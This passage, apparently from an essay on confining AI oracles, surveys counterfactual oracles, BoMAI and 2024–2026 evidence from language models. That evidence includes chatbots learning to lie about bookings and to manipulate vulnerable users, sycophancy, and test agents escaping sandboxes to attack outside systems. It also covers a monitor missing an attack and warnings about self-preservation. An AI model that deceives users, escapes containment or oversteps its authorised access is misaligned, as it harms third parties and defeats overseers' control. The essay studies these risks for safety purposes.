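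In the bank example, a forecast of 95% would now leave the risk at 20% whenever the forecast is scored. Its expected error would be 0.7225, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%. The oracle has no advance information about whether anyone will read its answer, so it gives the honest forecast of 20% every time. A message that persuades its keepers to release it would not improve its score either, because the score is fixed before they read the message.

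The drawback of this design is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, and the oracle predicted 6, it actually made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle scored on published forecasts could have predicted 10.5 and been exactly right, because publishing that forecast would have raised the profit to 10.5. The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation, since the network was far too simple to plan any.

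### Incentive without ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a general way to check designs like this. Their diagrams show the system's decision, its score and other relevant quantities, with arrows for causal effects. For a system that makes a single decision, they proved that it can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the score. (They first remove arrows for information that is no use to the decision.) The system also needs the ability to influence it, which requires a path from the decision. For an ordinary oracle, the important part of the diagram is

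answer → state of the world → score.

An ordinary oracle has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, its score is always zero, so it has no incentive to influence the world. When nobody reads the answer, it has the incentive but not the ability.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew Russell's design in the same notation. If human feedback determines a machine's reward, an arrow leads from the feedback to the reward, so the machine has a reason to influence what people say. In an assistance game, the reward depends directly on human preferences. The machine never sees the reward, and feedback only gives it evidence about those preferences.

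The diagrams rely on the assumption that a system acts as if it maximises its score. Many systems receive no score after training, and the paper calls the score "a kind of fiction" that is useful if it predicts behaviour. A diagram can therefore show that a design gives a system no reason to manipulate, but not that a trained system follows the design.

### What an unread oracle can answer

People can ask a counterfactual oracle a question only if an automatic system can later score the answer, as it can for questions about stock prices or bank failures. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody would have to test the treatment whenever nobody reads the answer. A question about the best climate policy for the next hundred years might take a hundred years to score. Russell's question about whether to ban autonomous weapons is even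 harder to score, because people would first have to agree on what counts as a right answer.

The keepers must also accept not knowing an answer once they lose it. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict that they will and forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. The two could then bring back the self-fulfilling forecast between them. Customers may also start a run even without a forecast, if they expect one every month and take its absence as a bad sign.

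The scoring system needs protection too. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate it, but the system processes the oracle's output exactly when the oracle has something to gain. A system that accepts only a single number between 0 and 1 leaves very little room for an attack. One that processes long written answers would be much harder to secure, so designers would face the confinement problem again on a smaller scale.

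Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, applied the same idea to agents. His agent works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs that action in the real one. Holtman used this approach to design an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can revise the agent's objective, so that the agent has less incentive to interfere with either.

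### A room that ends the episode

Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. Its objective has to cover only one answer at a time, because otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together lead to its release. Researchers call an objective episodic if it counts only the reward received before a set end point.

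*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines an episodic objective with a physical box. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives no reward for the remaining time. The agent tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode, and anything it makes the operator do outside comes too late to affect that reward.

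Suppose the oracle that sought more computing power is asked a hundred questions per episode and answers 70% of them correctly. If it stays in the room, it expects to score 70. If it persuades the operator to leave after ten questions to fetch better hardware, the episode ends and its expected score is 7. The hardware might help in later episodes, but those do not count. A breakout would therefore not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed, whereas in the earlier example a good enough chance of success was sufficient.

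The agent still has to learn that this is how the world works. Cohen and colleagues noticed that the agent might form another theory, in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

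Their solution is to favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking the room takes some memory, and tracking the outside world as well should take more. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

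Cohen and colleagues proved that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also proved that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over some of its early episodes. The proofs need several assumptions:

- The true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour must be among the theories the agent considers. This makes the agent far too demanding to run, since it has to simulate the whole world many times over.
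- Every sufficiently accurate theory that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world must use more memory than the true one. The only evidence for this is indirect: among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.
- No information may leave the room while the door is closed, and nobody may tamper with the computer.

The safety result also holds only in the limit, and it does not establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. This expectation is plausible, but *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about the early period.

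Even a safe BoMAI might not be very useful. The operator has to reward its answers before leaving the room, so the agent still gains from answers that only look right. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing a proposal outside and then asking the agent, in a new episode, for the best argument against the next proposal. They consider deception tolerable here because the agent has no ambitions outside the room, so people can keep adjusting the set-up. But the agent can still change the outside world by accident if the operator leaves the room convinced of something false and harmful.

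BoMAI qualifies Russell's conclusion about boxes. His oracle had the same incentive to reach outside however strong its box was, but BoMAI's box removes that incentive because nothing outside the closed door can affect its reward. If the operator could make a phone call from inside, outside events could affect the reward before the episode ended, and the incentive would return. Waiting a month to see how the agent's advice turned out before rewarding it would probably produce better advice, but it would also give the agent a reason to influence the outside world during that month.

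## Language models, containment failures and a new oracle proposal, 2024 to 2026

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are language models, which learn from human writing and answer in text. Some can also use tools, such as a web browser or a computer to run programs on. Russell had to reason about machines that nobody had built, but researchers can watch how language models behave.

### Does a trained model have a fixed objective?

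Developers train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, people or programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. After release, the model usually receives no reward.

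Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that reward sets how strongly each example changes a model in training, and is not what the trained model optimises. A model rewarded for correct answers may come to pursue correct answers or the approval of whoever marks them, or it may just pick up habits that happened to score well. Russell gave a similar warning in 2019, that arguments about a robot with a given purpose do not yield theorems about real machines.

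Turner's point weakens the case for inferring an oracle's goals from its reward. It is less reassuring about the oracle's behaviour, because training can select for manipulation even if the model has nothing like a goal of manipulating people.

### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to please their users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly collected new conversations and retrained the chatbot on the ratings until approval stopped rising. The conversations covered personal problems, risky decisions, politics and travel bookings.

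The booking assistant comes closest to Russell's oracle. Its booking tool returned an error that users could not see and did not like to hear about, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk them out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. When it cannot do what a user asks, it gets a better rating if the user stops asking, just as Russell's oracle would score better if it were asked easier questions.

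The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from making them, which is harder to detect. This is a small-scale example of the loophole principle in a chatbot that was far from superintelligent.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An example with invented approval scores shows why. Suppose good advice scores 0.8 with ordinary users and 0.2 with vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement scores 0.2 and 0.9. Good advice for everyone then averages 0.788, harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.214, and encouraging only the vulnerable 2% averages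 0.802. That is only 0.014 more than good advice for everyone, so a developer watching average approval would hardly notice the difference. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

The chatbot varied its answers at random and training reinforced the ones that users liked, so it did not need to plan any of this. That partly fills the gap in Russell's argument about whether an oracle considers its effects on people, because training can select answers for their effects even if the model never considers them. But the lack of planning also limits what the experiment can show about escape. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the chatbot learned only tricks that were rewarded at once. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour much worse. Ending the episode early, as BoMAI does,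 would not have helped, because the manipulation was rewarded within the episode.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the profiles of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. OpenAI soon saw a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed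 to like it.

### Two sets of containment failures

In 2026, AI agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computers, so they had switched off many of the safeguards that the customer versions have. The models had tools and had been told to break into something, which made them very different from an oracle that answers questions about Alzheimer's disease.

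Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving four versions of its model Claude. Each version had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

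Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At first it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that this belief came partly from biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also found that the models were reckless, willing to risk harm to finish the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

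One of Anthropic's follow-up tests bears on the old worry that a confined AI might talk its way out. Researchers gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool the monitor, but a monitor that relies on a model's account of events can fail even if the model has no plan to deceive.

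OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got online during tests that ran without direct internet access. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out. They also used the service to post messages to each other, although most of them were supposed to work alone. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test.

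OpenAI attributed the behaviour mainly to cheating on the test and persistence with tasks that looked impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The oracle in the earlier breakout example needed a 74% chance of success to justify breaking out only because it already did well inside its box. If it could solve nothing there, staying would be worth nothing, and any chance of success would justify breaking out.

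OpenAI has since begun to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earned 0.3 in the example and a successful breakout earned 0.95, attempting a breakout would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 32%. The new rewards reduce what the model gains by breaking out, while the company's stronger isolation lowers its chance of success.

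### What the failures say about Russell's difficulties

Russell expected an oracle to investigate its computers and its questioners. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they read the published paper and code behind the test to work out how it would be marked. They decided that they had to use the intended method as well as find the right flag, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's own marking program did not check the method, so the extra effort gained them nothing. One of Anthropic's models spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had a replica of the entire internet. These systems can clearly investigate, but they do not yet reliably draw the right conclusions.

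The OpenAI case also strongly supports Russell's claim that a system will seek resources that help with its task. Agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and pooled computing power across tests that were meant to be separate. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather login details and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them a drive to acquire power. But some agents refused to take part, and others got in each other's way.

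Only OpenAI's case directly supports Russell on firewalls, because its agents defeated a barrier the company had tested. Anthropic's case shows that people leave boxes open by accident, and that a model may then get out and keep going.

Neither case neatly fits the idea of a fixed objective. The OpenAI agents that showed concern about the marking program seem to have been pursuing the score itself, which Turner's argument gives no reason to expect. But OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it had identified as real, did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Russell's coffee robot would not respond to such a change in instructions. These models are easier to redirect than the machines in his argument,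 but they cannot be redirected reliably.

### Tools that become agents

Russell's plan for an oracle depended on its answers being valuable enough for developers to accept the restriction. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expected a system that only informs people to lose out to one that acts, because a person who has to approve and carry out every step slows the first one down. An agent can also become more intelligent, because choosing what to study and which computations to run are actions it can learn to do better. Russell had worried about the same choice of computations inside an otherwise sound calculator.

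The history of language models supports Gwern's economic argument more clearly than his argument about intelligence. Much of the models' ability comes from predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no action in the world, so a company could in principle build a very capable predictor and stop there. Companies instead gave their models tools and trained the models to use them. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, companies did this because it makes business sense and users want it. In some of Anthropic's test runs, a single agent did 34 hours of work.

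The same pressure led OpenAI to connect its sealed test machines to the package service, because agents needed to install software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it access. Warnings did not always lead to tighter containment. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who responded to an outage in July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

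OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and kept its largest planned run on hold. It later scrapped a model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. OpenAI was willing to accept costly delays and cancel a product, but it did not stop building agents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who had tried to mediate between Russell and LeCun in 2019, has since proposed his own oracle, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025). Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI, is a co-author. Scientist AI is close to the sound Bayesian calculator that Russell had recommended, but it uses neural networks to make the calculation practical.

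The design has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a weight, which is higher if the theory is simple and predicts the data well. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories of a new drug start out equally likely, and the trial results had a 20% chance of occurring if the drug works but only a 5% chance if it does not. The theory that it works now has a weight of 0.8. If patients recover 70% of the time when the drug works and 40% when it does not, the answer for the next patient is

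0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

An ordinary language model learns to produce text like what people write. Scientist AI would instead treat a written claim as something to explain. If someone wrote that a drug works, it would take as fact only that they wrote it. The explanation could be that the drug works, that the writer was mistaken, or that the writer was selling it.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to be indifferent to what happens after it answers, so its training rewards it for approaching the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting weights. Those probabilities don't depend on what anyone does with the answer, so the system would gain no reward by causing a bank run to make its forecast come true. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, it could also answer questions that nobody will ever be able to score. They also suggest using it to estimate the chance that an agent's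 proposed action will cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

The guarantee applies to exact probabilities, which no computer can calculate for theories of the whole world. A neural network would only approximate them, and Turner's point about reward applies to its training too. The training target does not reward manipulation, but the trained network could still tend to manipulate people. If developers keep retraining the system on data that its own answers have influenced, some of the incentive to shape the world may return.

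People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent quite easily. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the combined system would pursue one using all of the predictor's knowledge. Scientist AI therefore addresses the machine's incentives but does not restrict its owners from connecting it to the world.

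Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The wider problem remained open in late 2026. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He also argued that a system confined to a data centre throughout training could still come out with abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling.

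### Russell in 2026

Russell responded to the cancelled OpenAI model with "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, an interview published in October. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the same interview, gives more of his reasoning. He regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because people took it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He said the standard model had worked in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive to the lift or greet a visitor, and its builders could foresee most of the consequences.

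This sounds more pessimistic than *Human Compatible* but is consistent with it. In that book, Russell proposed an alternative that does not depend on perfect alignment, a machine that never becomes certain of human preferences. Developers did not build the agents of 2026 that way, so those agents do not test his proposal.

Russell has changed his account of self-preservation more noticeably. In 2019 he told LeCun and Pinker that a machine would try to stay switched on because that helps with almost any objective. By November 2026 he was warning that a system might also learn self-preservation from the human data it imitates, and take "pre-emptive" action against people (Hindustan Times, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, 2026). If he is right, developers may be giving systems this instinct simply by training them on human writing, though LeCun saw no reason for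 anyone to build it in. A box would then have to hold a system that tries to stay running even when doing so doesn't help with its task.

Russell has also become less hopeful about the developers who would have to confine AI. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view that company leaders are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like to stop but expects to lose the business to competitors by stopping alone. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In 2018 Russell had hoped to persuade developers to build an oracle first, but in the October interview he called for governments to certify models before companies may sell them, as they do with passenger aircraft. Certification before sale would not have stopped the break-ins of 2026, which happened while the developers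 were still testing.
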